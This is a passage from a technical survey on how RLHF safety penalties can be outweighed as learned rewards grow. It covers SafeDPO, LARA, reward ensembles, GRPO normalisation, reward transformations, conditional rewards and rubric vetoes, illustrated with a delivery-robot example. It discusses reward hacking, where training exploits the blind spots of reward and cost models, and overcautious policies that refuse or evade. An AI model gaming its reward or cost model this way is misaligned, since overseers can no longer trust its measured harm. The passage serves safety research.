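| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38.0% | 22.2% | 39.8% |
| RAD, one position only | 88% | 39.6% | 28.6% | 31.8% |
| RAD, CVaR | 97% | 28.6% | 46.5% | 24.9% |
| RAD, exponential weights | 96% | 28.0% | 52.2% | 19.9% |

The equal-weight version did no better than Safe RLHF, as the algebra suggests. The benefit came from putting more weight on harmful answers. The CVaR version was safer than Safe RLHF but had lower reward scores, while the exponential version was about as helpful as Safe RLHF. The differences on HarmBench were modest and varied between seeds.

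RAD enforces its constraint with a Lagrange multiplier, so the multiplier still lags behind a growing reward. A better measure of harm improves the signal the multiplier responds to, but does not make it respond faster.

### Swapping preferences instead of weighing them

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It treats $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as the reward for a response and fits it to the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss. *SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) adapts DPO to a hard constraint, starting from an objective in which every unsafe response has a reward of minus infinity. The best policy then gives unsafe responses zero probability, and any safe response is preferred to any unsafe one.

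This leads to a rule for editing the training data. If the preferred response is safe, the comparison stays as it is. If the preferred response is unsafe and the other is safe, the labels are swapped so that the safe response is preferred. If both are unsafe, the comparison is dropped.

Suppose, as before, that people who ignore safety prefer the delivery robot's shortcut to the safe route in 98.2% of comparisons. After the swap, the safe route wins every comparison, and it would still do so if people preferred the shortcut 99.9% of the time. More consistent preferences can therefore no longer outweigh the safety label. People's preferences still determine the choice between the safe route and the canal path, since both are safe.

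SafeDPO also has an optional margin $\Delta$, which applies only when one response is safe and the other is unsafe. The loss is then $-\log\sigma(g-\Delta)$, where $g$ is the current gap in favour of the safe response. When the gap and margin are both 2, the push to widen the gap is about four times as strong as without the margin. Kim and colleagues prove that the margin doesn't change the best policy, which makes sense because the ideal gap is infinite either way. *BSO* (2026), a later paper on safety alignment, points out that the margin is a heuristic that doesn't follow from the original objective.

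The theory assumes that the starting model has some minimum chance of giving a safe response to every prompt. In practice, training stops with finite gaps, so unsafe responses become unlikely but not impossible. The method also depends entirely on the safety labels. If an annotator wrongly marks the shortcut as safe, the comparison keeps its original order and training favours the shortcut.

According to a summary of *SafeDPO*, 96.87% of the trained model's responses were harmless on a standard test set, and training was 25 times faster than with Safe RLHF. The experiments varied the margin and the model's size, from 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. SafeDPO has no reward model, so there are no reward scores to rescale.

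An earlier variant, from *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024), keeps the limit on average cost. It avoids reinforcement learning by combining DPO with a multiplier, but still requires finding the right balance between reward and cost. The paper reports higher rewards than a Safe RLHF approach under the same safety constraint.

### Setting the penalty after training

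A designer can also leave the language model unchanged and apply the penalty when it answers. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) do this with LARA, the method in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*. As in Pandit and colleagues' approach without further training, a program chooses among several candidate answers, here picking the one with the highest $r - \lambda c$.

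LARA finds $\lambda$ by minimising a function of one variable on a small set of prompts:

$$g(\lambda) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}} \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda c(x,y)}{\beta}\right)\right] + \lambda d$$

The slope of $g$ is the limit $d$ minus the average cost of the best policy for that $\lambda$. Raising $\lambda$ never raises this average cost, so the program can repeatedly halve the search interval until the cost equals the limit.

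For a delivery robot that starts by taking the shortcut half the time, with $\beta = 1$ and a limit of 10%, the search gives $\lambda = 4\rho + 2.2$, which is 6.2 at $\rho = 1$. If the robot generates four candidate routes per trip and picks the one with the highest score, it takes the shortcut only when all four are shortcuts, because the safe route scores higher. This happens on 6% of trips. The rate differs from the 10% limit because choosing the best of a few candidates only approximates the policy in the formula.

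If a new reward model doubles $\rho$ and the designer keeps $\lambda$ at 6.2, the shortcut scores higher. The robot takes it whenever at least one candidate is a shortcut, which happens on 94% of trips. Repeating the search raises $\lambda$ to 10.2 and brings shortcuts back down to 6% of trips. LARA's penalty is therefore as vulnerable to such changes between calibrations as any other fixed coefficient, but recalibrating takes a short search instead of a new training run.

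In tests on Llama 3.2-3B, LARA selected $\lambda = 0.6$. Lower values violated the cost limit, and higher values met it but reduced helpfulness more than necessary. Safe RLHF gave the best combination of helpfulness and harmlessness. Separate reward and cost models rated LARA's answers as more helpful than SafeDPO's and about as harmless.

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, results differed little between values of $\lambda$, even between 0 and 2. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge, whose ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the separate models. Another possibility is that $\lambda$ changes the cost model's scores more than it changes actual harm.

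None of the main experiments with Safe RLHF, RePO, HC-RLHF, RAD or LARA multiplied the learned reward by different constants to test whether the safety limit still held. LARA's comparison of $\lambda$ values comes closest, because lowering $\lambda$ affects the choice among candidates in the same way as enlarging the reward. With $\lambda = 2$, the reward could be multiplied by about 3.3 before the average cost exceeded the limit, but with the calibrated value of 0.6, it could not be increased at all without exceeding the limit.

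## How can several reward models be combined so that harm is not outvoted?

The methods in the previous section mostly combined one reward model with one cost model. Many systems have more models, and designers must combine all the scores into a single number before training can use them. Designers train several models for two reasons. One is to form an *ensemble*, a group of models that all score the same quality, so that combining them reduces the effect of any one model's mistakes. The other is to measure something, such as harm, that the other models may not measure at all. If a designer averages the harm score with the rest, the other scores can outweigh it.

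Suppose five models score the delivery robot's routes. All five give the safe route 6. Four give the shortcut 10, but the fifth, the only one that recognises the crowded square, gives it 0. The shortcut averages 8, so the robot takes it. To keep the robot on the safe route, the fifth model would have to score the shortcut below −10. If a refit doubled the other four models' scores, the fifth would have to score it below −26. If the designer instead uses the lowest of the five scores for each route, the shortcut gets 0 and the robot takes the safe route, with or without the doubling.

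### Ensembles that score the same thing

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues compared three ways of combining five reward models that differed only in their random seeds: taking the average score, taking the minimum, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average so that disagreement lowered the score. They used a larger reward model in place of human judges, and in some runs they deliberately made a quarter of the labels wrong.

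When a program picked the best of up to 12,500 candidate responses, using the minimum or the variance penalty led to no overoptimisation, but using the average did when some labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules prevented overoptimisation only when combined with a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01). A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which made the final policy considerably worse.

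Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, got less encouraging results with human preference data. They pretrained five language models with different seeds and trained five reward models from each. All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. Their scores differed much more on the responses of a policy trained against one of them, especially between reward models from different pretraining runs.

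Diverse pretraining therefore helped. When candidate summaries were chosen by the ensemble's average score, ensembles with different pretraining beat the starting model 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles with shared pretraining and 85.3% for single models. But all the members shared some mistakes. About 8% of the responses in the preference data were lists, yet after training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Combining scores cannot correct an error that all the models make. If none of the robot's five models had recognised the crowded square, the shortcut's lowest score would have been 10.

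The minimum also requires the models' scores to share a zero point. Bradley–Terry training leaves that point arbitrary, and Eisenstein and colleagues warn that the minimum is meaningless if each model's scores are shifted by a different constant. Suppose the robot's fifth model adds 7 to both of its scores, which leaves its ranking of the routes unchanged. It now gives the safe route 13 and the shortcut 7. The lowest score from any model is then 6 for the safe route and 7 for the shortcut, so the robot takes the shortcut. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by training each model to keep the sum of the two scores in every comparison close to zero. They still found the minimum worse overall than the other rules, though the differences were usually small.

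Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula. For $K$ models with scores $r_1,\dots,r_K$, the cautious reward is

$$\tilde r = -\beta\,\log\!\left(\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{-r_i/\beta}\right)$$

The formula gives the average score when $\beta$ is large and the minimum when $\beta$ is very small. If the scores follow a normal distribution, it equals the average minus $1/(2\beta)$ times the variance. For the shortcut's original scores of 10, 10, 10, 10 and 0, the formula gives 7.0 at $\beta = 10$, so the robot takes the shortcut, and 1.6 at $\beta = 1$, so it doesn't.

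The normal approximation can be too cautious. At $\beta = 1$ it gives the shortcut a score of −2, which is lower than any of the five models' scores. Hahami and colleagues still recommend it as a default, because five models are too few to estimate the finer shape of the distribution. Even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71%. They derive the formula but do not test it in training.

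Multiplying every score by $\rho$ has the same effect on the choice as dividing $\beta$ by $\rho$, which moves the formula towards the minimum. An ensemble with a frozen $\beta$ therefore becomes more cautious as its scores grow, while a frozen harm penalty becomes weaker. This added caution helps only if at least one member gives the harmful option a low score.

Recent work tries to establish when disagreement between the reward models in an ensemble is informative. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) examines when averaging evaluators can reduce reward hacking, and cites an earlier finding that disagreement within an ensemble was only weakly related to actual error. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) uses the reward model's estimate of its own uncertainty instead of disagreement between models, and gives uncertain scores less influence on training.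 It reports less reward hacking on three datasets, one of them about safety.

A designer could combine ensembles with separate harm models by training several harm models, using the highest harm score that any of them assigns, and keeping that score out of the usefulness average. This makes it less likely that a danger goes undetected because one model misses it, but the designer must still decide how to weigh the harm score against the reward.

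### Dividing by the spread

*Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a widely used algorithm for training language models, generates a group of responses to each prompt and adds up each response's rewards. It then subtracts the group's average from each total and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the *advantage*, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages each response.

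GRPO adds the rewards before dividing, so the division leaves their relative weight unchanged. In a group with one shortcut and one safe route at $\rho = 2$, the robot's shortcut still gets an advantage of 0.71 and the safe route gets −0.71.

Adding the rewards first also discards information. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two responses and two rewards, each of which is 0 or 1. The totals could be 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2. GRPO assigns advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 in all three cases, even though in the second case one response earns both rewards and the other earns neither. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) proves that the same problem affects rewards that can take any value. GRPO cannot distinguish a useful but harmful answer from a moderately useful and moderately safe one if their totals are equal.

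The method in *GDPO* normalises each reward separately before adding them. In the example, totals of 0 and 2 then give advantages of −1.41 and 1.41, twice as large as for 0 and 1. For a frozen safety term, the more important consequence is that $\rho$ cancels:

$$\frac{\rho R - \operatorname{mean}(\rho R)}{\operatorname{std}(\rho R)} = \frac{R - \operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(R)}$$

For the robot, the shortcut scores 0.71 on reward and −0.71 on cost, whatever the value of $\rho$, so any weight above 1 on the normalised cost favours the safe route. The drawback, as with gradient balancing, is that the method treats a real increase in the shortcut's value like a change of units.

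Separate normalisation also makes the penalty depend on how many responses in the group are harmful. If one of 16 responses is harmful, the normalised costs of harmful and harmless responses differ by 4. If eight are harmful, they differ by only 1.9. The same frozen weight therefore penalises harm about twice as strongly when harm is rare. This is probably useful late in training, but it makes the penalty weaker at the start, when harmful responses are more common.

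Xu and colleagues, whose medical system has many rewards, measure each reward's average and standard deviation on the starting model before training and then freeze them, so that the scale doesn't shift with every group. The designer has to measure these statistics again after each refit, because if a refit doubles a reward and the designer keeps the old statistics, the normalised reward doubles too. Xu and colleagues also clip normalised scores at a threshold such as 5, which limits the damage if someone forgets to remeasure.

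The same team first tried adjusting the weights so that every reward contributed equally to the total, but training became unstable. When the model scored well on an easy reward such as formatting, the system cut that reward's weight and raised the weights of harder ones, and the model's formatting then got worse. On 100 difficult medical questions, doctors found 21 severe errors with equal contributions and 9 with a scheme that gave more weight to rewards on which the model was doing badly or seemed unsafe.

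The more recent *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) corrects a different problem. GRPO divides the total reward by its standard deviation, which a reward with a large range can dominate. In one of the paper's examples, a single reward accounts for 91% of the variance. CorrGRPO instead divides by the square root of the sum of all correlations between rewards, which does not depend on their scale. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with CorrGRPO solved an average of 51.5% of programming problems across four tests, compared with 47.3% for GRPO and 48.9% for GDPO.

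CorrGRPO deliberately preserves the relative weights of the rewards, so it doesn't protect a frozen penalty. At $\rho = 2$ it would still favour the robot's shortcut. In a group containing both of the robot's routes, reward and safety are perfectly opposed, so their correlations sum to zero. Only a small constant then prevents division by zero, and the resulting update could be very large. Hu and colleagues report that CorrGRPO better balances usefulness and security for AI agents, where rewards do conflict, though seldom this completely.

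### Transforming scores before adding them

Normalisation changes the units of a score but still lets a very good score on one count make up for a very bad one on another. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, limit this by first asking how likely a response is to be good enough. They call a response good if people would prefer it to a chosen *reference response*. Under the Bradley–Terry model the probability of this is $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$, where $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference's score. If judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness are independent once the prompt and response are known, the probability of being good at both is the product of the two. Its logarithm is a sum:

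$$u = \log\sigma\big(r_{\text{help}} - r_{\text{help}}^{\text{ref}}\big) + \log\sigma\big(r_{\text{safe}} - r_{\text{safe}}^{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Subtracting the reference's score also removes the arbitrary constant. A response that beats the reference 90% of the time on both counts has the same total raw score as one that beats it 45% of the time on one count and 99% on the other. After the transformation, the first has an 81% probability of being good on both counts and the second has a 45% probability, so training favors the balanced response.

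This puts a ceiling on what helpfulness can buy. A response that equals the reference on both counts has centred scores of (0, 0) and a combined probability of $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac14$. Let $s$ be another response's centred harmlessness score. Since the probability for helpfulness can never exceed 1, that response can beat the reference only if

$$\sigma(s) > \tfrac14 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad s > -\ln 3 \approx -1.1$$

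If people comparing harmlessness would choose a response over the reference less than a quarter of the time, no amount of helpfulness can make it score higher than the reference at any value of $\rho$.

But the guarantee covers only comparisons with the reference, and the available safe answers may be less helpful than the reference. Below the reference, the log-sigmoid is almost a straight line, so a polite refusal with a centred helpfulness score of −2 gets about −2.1 for helpfulness at $\rho = 1$ and −20 at $\rho = 10$. Growth in the learned reward can therefore still penalise a safe answer heavily, even though it can no longer give a harmful answer a large bonus.

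Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, use a curve from economics with a similar shape. It follows the *Inada conditions*, under which an extra unit of a good is worth a great deal to someone who has almost none and very little to someone who has plenty. With the settings they chose, the transformed reward is

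$$T(r) = \begin{cases}\log(r-\tau+1) & \text{if } r>\tau\\ 2\,(r-\tau) & \text{if } r\le\tau\end{cases}$$

where $\tau$ is the score that counts as satisfactory.

Both transformations depend heavily on where the designer sets the reference or threshold for helpfulness. Suppose the delivery robot's safe route scores 0 for harmlessness, the shortcut scores −5, and the harmlessness reference is 0. The table gives the value of $\rho$ above which the robot takes the shortcut, assuming that a refit rescales the helpfulness reference along with the reward.

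| Reference for helpfulness | Plain sum | Log-sigmoid on both scores | Inada on both scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, the safe route's reward | 1.25 | Never | About 5,500 |
| 8, halfway between the routes | 1.25 | 2.16 | 2.09 |
| 10, the shortcut's reward | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The designer has to set the standard for helpfulness at a level that safe options can reach. When the safe route meets that standard, the transformations make it extremely hard for extra helpfulness to outweigh the penalty. They are no better than a plain sum if only the shortcut meets it.

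Wang and colleagues suggest the 85th percentile of the starting model's responses as a default reference, and they used the 75th for helpfulness when they trained on both rewards. These levels are sensible for ordinary questions, but a refusal of a dangerous request would probably score far below either one, where a larger $\rho$ does the most damage. A lower reference for such requests would give better protection.

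In the experiments, a response counted as a success only if it beat the starting model's median for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The transformed sum did better than the best of nine weighted sums of raw scores at every level of drift from the starting model. The advantage was largest when drift was high and training on raw scores had begun to exploit the reward models' mistakes. In a test on helpfulness, neither subtracting the reference nor applying the log-sigmoid function was enough alone. All the prompts for the combined training came from a helpfulness dataset, so the results are weak evidence about prompts that mainly invite harm.

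Maura-Rivero and colleagues transformed only the harmlessness score. A larger language model compared the new model's answers with those of a model trained on the plain sum. Excluding ties, it preferred the new model's answers 75% of the time for harmlessness and 52% for helpfulness. For the robot, transforming only harmlessness doubles the penalty from 5 to 10, which moves the switch from $\rho = 1.25$ to $\rho = 2.5$. This widens the safety margin, but a growing reward still uses it up in the same way.

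When they removed the doubling below the threshold and kept the rest of the transformation, the model became much more evasive and its helpfulness fell sharply. This is puzzling, because one would normally expect a lighter penalty on harm to have the opposite effect.

### Paying for usefulness only if the answer is safe

A *conditional reward* does not add the two scores at all. The system earns the learned reward only if it first meets another criterion:

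$$r'(x,y) = \begin{cases} r_\phi(x,y) & \text{if } y \text{ is safe}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Liu and colleagues compared this approach with changing the weights. They trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens (pieces of words). Keeping answers short was much easier than getting them right, so the model learned that first, and its accuracy dropped for a while.

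Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0.5, to give accuracy priority, changed the share of overlong answers on problems from a difficult competition by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly relaxed the length limit. Giving the length reward only for correct answers raised accuracy on the competition problems from 53.1% to 57.7% with GDPO, but also raised the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%. After this change, adjusting the weight had a more predictable effect.

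None of these tasks involved harm. The rewards measured accuracy, format, length and software bugs, and the easy reward depended on the hard one. Safety may be easier than usefulness for a language model, because refusing is often enough. Making usefulness depend on safety would then make the hard reward depend on the easy one, the reverse of what worked for Liu and colleagues, and the model might learn to refuse everything before it learned to be useful.

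A conditional reward removes the effect of scale. If the robot earns nothing for the shortcut, the safe route's $6\rho$ beats the shortcut's 0 at every positive $\rho$. But this works only if the safe route's reward is positive. Subtracting 8 from both original rewards leaves the robot's preferences unchanged, but gives the safe route −2 and the shortcut 2. The condition then replaces the shortcut's 2 with 0, which is still better than −2, so the robot takes the shortcut at every positive $\rho$, and a larger $\rho$ widens the margin.

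In *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026) analyse this problem for a simulated four-legged robot with an arm. Their training method multiplies the robot's reward by $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ rises with the size of a safety violation and is 1 for the most serious violations, such as falling over. The factor applies to the current reward and all later ones in the same run.

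Robot designers usually include penalties for wasting power and for jerky movement, and the factor shrinks these too when the robot breaks a rule. Suppose a movement earns 1 for the task and loses 3 for its power use, a total of −2. If it also breaks a rule and $\delta$ is 0.25, the total improves to −1.5. If $\delta$ is 1, it improves to 0. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues point out that wasting power and breaking rules tend to occur together, because the forceful movements that use a lot of power also exceed the joints' limits.

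They solved this by making every reward non-negative. Instead of subtracting a penalty for power use $\psi$, they add a reward of $e^{-\psi/\mu}$, where $\mu$ is a constant. This reward is 1 when the robot uses no power and approaches 0 as power use grows, so a violation can only reduce the total. The trained robot spent as little as a tenth as much time breaking the less serious rules as a robot trained without constraints, and it never broke the most serious ones. That comparison supports the method as a whole, and the non-negative rewards are only one part of it.

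A partial reduction can also be too small. For the less serious rules, $\delta$ never exceeds 0.25. At every $\rho$, the delivery robot would keep 7.5 of the shortcut's reward of 10 on a single trip, more than the safe route's 6. Over many trips, repeated shortcuts would also reduce its future rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, always taking the shortcut would be worth about 29, compared with 600 for always taking the safe route. A chatbot that gives one answer per run has no later rewards to lose, so it would need a larger reduction.

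The sign problem is serious for language models because Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero. A team could test a conditional reward successfully, refit the reward model, and find that most scores had become negative, so unsafe answers now earned more than safe ones. Mapping the scores to between 0 and 1 with a sigmoid prevents this.

Even then, the condition gives a harmful answer a reward of zero, which may be only slightly less than the reward for a refusal. Suppose a refusal scores −4 before the sigmoid and 0.02 after it, the KL coefficient is 0.1, and the starting model refuses a dangerous request 1% of the time and otherwise gives a harmful answer. The best policy then refuses only 1.2% of the time. If the designer adds 1 to the reward of every safe answer, the best policy refuses 99.6% of the time. A reward that depends on safety therefore works best with a separate bonus for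 safe answers.

### Vetoes in rubrics

Recent training methods often replace the single score with a *rubric*, a list of criteria that a judge model checks one by one. Some of these criteria serve as vetoes. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the total rubric score by 1 if the response meets every veto criterion and by 0 if it fails any. It uses these criteria to catch tricks for getting high scores, not to catch harm, but the same formula could enforce safety rules. The formula needs the same precaution about negative scores.

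*V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to describe images faithfully, has a similar rule. If the judge confirms that a response contains a listed error, the response loses its credit for both the final answer and the rest of the rubric. Since all of that credit lies between 0 and 1, losing it can never help.

A veto increases the effect of the judge's mistakes. If a rubric has ten veto criteria and the judge wrongly reports a violation of each one 2% of the time, independently, about 18% of faultless answers get no reward. The judge can also lack the information it needs. In *V-Rubrics*, it receives the response and the criterion but not the image, so its accuracy is limited by how well the criterion describes the error.

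*RUBAS* (2026) applies rubrics directly to the safety of AI agents, but breaking a non-negotiable criterion only gives the agent a penalty score on the affected dimension. The system then takes a weighted average of all the dimensions, using fixed weights between 0 and 3. Because the scores are normalised, no dimension can gain influence through growth in scale, but other dimensions can still outvote safety.

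Suppose an agent is scored from 0 to 1 on three equally weighted dimensions, one of which is safety. An agent that breaks a safety rule scores 0 on safety, but if it gets full marks on the other two dimensions, it averages 0.67. An agent that safely refuses and earns nothing else averages 0.33. Raising the weight on safety to 3 and keeping the others at 1 changes these averages to 0.4 and 0.6, so the safe refusal scores higher.

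## How else can learning defeat a safety term that stays frozen?

Several methods in the previous section keep the learned reward on a fixed scale so it cannot grow large enough to outweigh a frozen penalty. But learning can also change what gets a high reward, and it changes the responses that the safety term has to score. A frozen term also keeps any mistakes it started with.

### A learned reward that pays for harm

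Suppose the learned reward includes a bonus of $k$ for every unit of cost. The objective is then

$$R + kC - wC \;=\; R - (w-k)\,C$$

The coefficient in the code is still $w$, but the net weight on harm is only $w-k$. A refit could give the delivery robot a bonus for entering the crowded square, perhaps because customers there enjoyed the service. A bonus of 1 would make the two routes tie at 6, and any larger bonus would send the robot through the square.

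Growth in scale can only shrink the relative weight towards zero, whereas cancellation can make it negative. At $k = 6$ the net weight is −1, so the robot would choose a route through the square over an equally fast route around it.

Helpfulness labels can create such a bonus. When annotators rank helpfulness separately from harm, as they did for Safe RLHF, they rank a complete answer to a dangerous request above a refusal. A reward model fitted to many such comparisons learns to score harmful detail highly when the question is dangerous. Suppose two answers differ only by one unit of cost. If annotators find the higher-cost answer more helpful 73% of the time, $k$ is 1 under the Bradley–Terry model. At 95%, it is about 3. Separate labels also remove any credit that the reward would have given for refusing.

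In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) measured this conflict by training reward models on 42,000 comparisons, varying the mixture from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%. Models trained only on helpfulness preferred the more harmful response significantly more often than chance. This establishes the sign of $k$, but not its size, for conversations in which people were trying to provoke harm. In larger models, accuracy recovered quickly as the mixture moved away from either extreme. Adding some harmlessness data to the learned reward's training data therefore reduces $k$, but the next refit could raise it again.

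A reward for user satisfaction can have a similar effect. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) used regression to find which features of a response raised or lowered such a reward. Cautious phrases and plain refusals lowered it in every environment. In some environments, responses could also gain reward harmlessly, for example by asking the user a question, so harmful responses were not the only way to earn it. A designer could use the same kind of regression to estimate $k$, but would need to run it on dangerous prompts. The average across all prompts could be close to zero because most questions have no harmful answer.

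The three ways of holding safety fixed respond differently. A fixed penalty needs a margin, because at $k = 3$ the shortcut earns 7 more than the safe route, so the penalty's weight must be above 7 instead of 4. A Lagrange multiplier rises from 4 to 7 automatically, but with a step size of 0.1 and 100 trips per update, the robot takes 3,000 more shortcuts than its limit allows while the multiplier rises. A hard constraint that forbids the shortcut works at every $k$. A limit on average cost also holds, but it gives the robot a reason to use its whole allowance. Even if the square saved no time, the robot would still cross it on 10% of trips for any positive $k$.

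Dividing each score by its own spread limits the damage but does not remove it. After this normalisation, $k$ equals the correlation between reward and cost, which cannot exceed 1. If the correlation is 0.8, a weight of 1.2 leaves a net weight of 0.4.

OpenAI's method in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) makes the reward conditional on safety, so harmful detail cannot earn a bonus. The helpfulness score also gives credit for safe alternatives and well-reasoned refusals, which directly reduces $k$. Both parts still depend on a model that can identify unsafe responses.

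### A cost model fitted to an earlier policy

A cost model learns to recognize harm from responses that an earlier policy wrote. Suppose the robot later finds a path through a school playground, which never appeared in the cost model's training data. The path gets a reward of 9, and the cost model gives it a cost of 0 because it resembles an ordinary footpath.

With the fixed penalty of 5, the playground scores 9, the safe route 6 and the shortcut 5, so the robot crosses the playground on every trip. A hard constraint of zero cost also permits this, because the measured cost is 0. A multiplier makes things worse, because the measured cost is 0.1 below the limit and $\lambda$ therefore falls from 4 to 1 over 300 updates. Once $\lambda$ drops below 1, the shortcut scores higher than the playground, and the robot starts taking it on 10% of trips. The robot now crosses either a playground or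 a crowded square on every trip, while its measured cost averages the permitted 0.1.

All three methods fail because they use the same score. Training also tends to exploit the cost model's errors. A harmful response that the cost model mistakes for a safe one earns its full reward with no penalty, so training makes it more likely.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the classic measurements of how a fixed score fails under this pressure. A reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judges, and smaller ones, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from its choices. As training raised a small model's score, the large model's score first rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, this curve described the large model's score well:

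$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

Here $d$ measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the true score peaks at about 1.4 when the divergence is 7.4, and returns to its starting value by a divergence of 55. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so the policy could move further before the true score began to fall. Gao and colleagues attributed most of the decline to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. They also warned that their curves might not hold for systems that can deliberately manipulate a reward model.

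These experiments concerned rewards, but a cost model is the same kind of network, and training pushes its score down just as it pushes a reward up. An outdated harm score can make a system useless as well as dangerous. Bai and colleagues saw a harmlessness score fail in the opposite direction from the playground, when some of their early policies recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Crowdworkers had marked the more harmful of two responses, so the data showed what to avoid but contained little about how to answer a sensitive question well. The policies' harmlessness scores had moved into the upper tail of the scores in the comparison data.

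More data from the old policy may not solve this. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes overoptimisation to a change in the distribution of responses combined with a reward model that cannot represent human preferences perfectly. Such a model is the best fit for the responses in its data, but a different policy's responses would need a different fit. Training may therefore miss the best policy even with unlimited data from the old one.

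Where more data does help, it helps slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove an upper bound on the improvement in true reward that $M$ comparisons can support:

$$\Delta \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

$K$ is the permitted divergence from the starting policy, $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards among responses, and $p$ is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further drift cannot raise the bound. In the most favourable case, $p = 1$, the logarithm is 13.3 for 300,000 comparisons, the largest number used in the experiments. Doubling the logarithm would take about 180 billion comparisons. A law of this shape closely fitted the experimental results, which came from proxy reward models of up to 4 billion parameters and a 70-billion-parameter model in place of human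 judges.

The theorem assumes that the pairs to compare were chosen without knowledge of the rewards, so it doesn't limit a designer who keeps collecting judgements on whatever the current policy has learned to do.

### Frozen and refreshed reward models

Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit of refreshing from their curve. If a designer covers the same total distance with $n$ reward models in turn, the final score rises by $\beta d\log n$. In the example above, four reward models would give a true score of about 5.1 at the distance where a single one gives zero. They assumed, without testing, that every new model is as good as the first and that distances add up.

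Later experiments support the direction of this estimate. Bai and colleagues trained two policies with 52 billion parameters, one on comparisons of responses from early models only and the other on a set that also included responses from later models. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy, and because the two sets were the same size, the benefit did not come from having more data. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, the true score of the policy trained on the first reward model fell below zero beyond a divergence of about 200, while the scores of policies trained on refreshed reward models stayed positive. Gains levelled off after about three rounds.

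In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) provide one of the most direct comparisons between a frozen reward and one that keeps learning. Their reward is a small classifier trained to distinguish expert demonstrations from the policy's own responses, using eight features such as helpfulness, harmlessness and length. They froze one version after the first fit and kept refitting the other to recent responses.

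The frozen classifier scored longer responses higher. When training started from a model already fine-tuned on the demonstrations, the average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens with the frozen classifier, compared with about 648 with a refitted one. By the end of training, the frozen classifier ranked the policy's responses above the experts' about 92% of the time. A language model compared each trained policy's responses with those of the original model. The percentages are the shares of these comparisons that the trained policy won, excluding ties.

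| Starting point | Features | Frozen reward | Refitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | All eight | 67.0% | 72.1% |
| Fine-tuned model | All eight | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Original model | Without length | 83.2% | 84.6% |
| Fine-tuned model | Without length | 83.7% | 84.6% |

Refitting made a large difference only when the reward contained a feature the policy could exploit. Removing length worked almost as well as refitting, and much better for the original model. A designer who can find the fault in a frozen term may therefore be able to repair it without letting the whole term change. That is easier with eight named features than with a cost model that has billions of parameters.

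A frozen score does not always fail. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), researchers calibrated a judge once on answers by four other models, froze it, and used it to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Over 25,600 responses, the average reward never exceeded the trained model's true accuracy, and the gap stayed flat. The test covered only questions with an answer key, and a longer run or a stronger model might have exposed errors in the judge that this test did not.

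Refreshing has its own problems. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) alternates between updating the reward model and the policy, and reports that earlier algorithms of this type collapsed after some number of batches. The source of the new information also matters. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) updates the reward model through self-supervision on the current policy's responses. If a harm model were updated this way, the policy it scores could influence the scoring standard without anyone having looked at the policy's responses.

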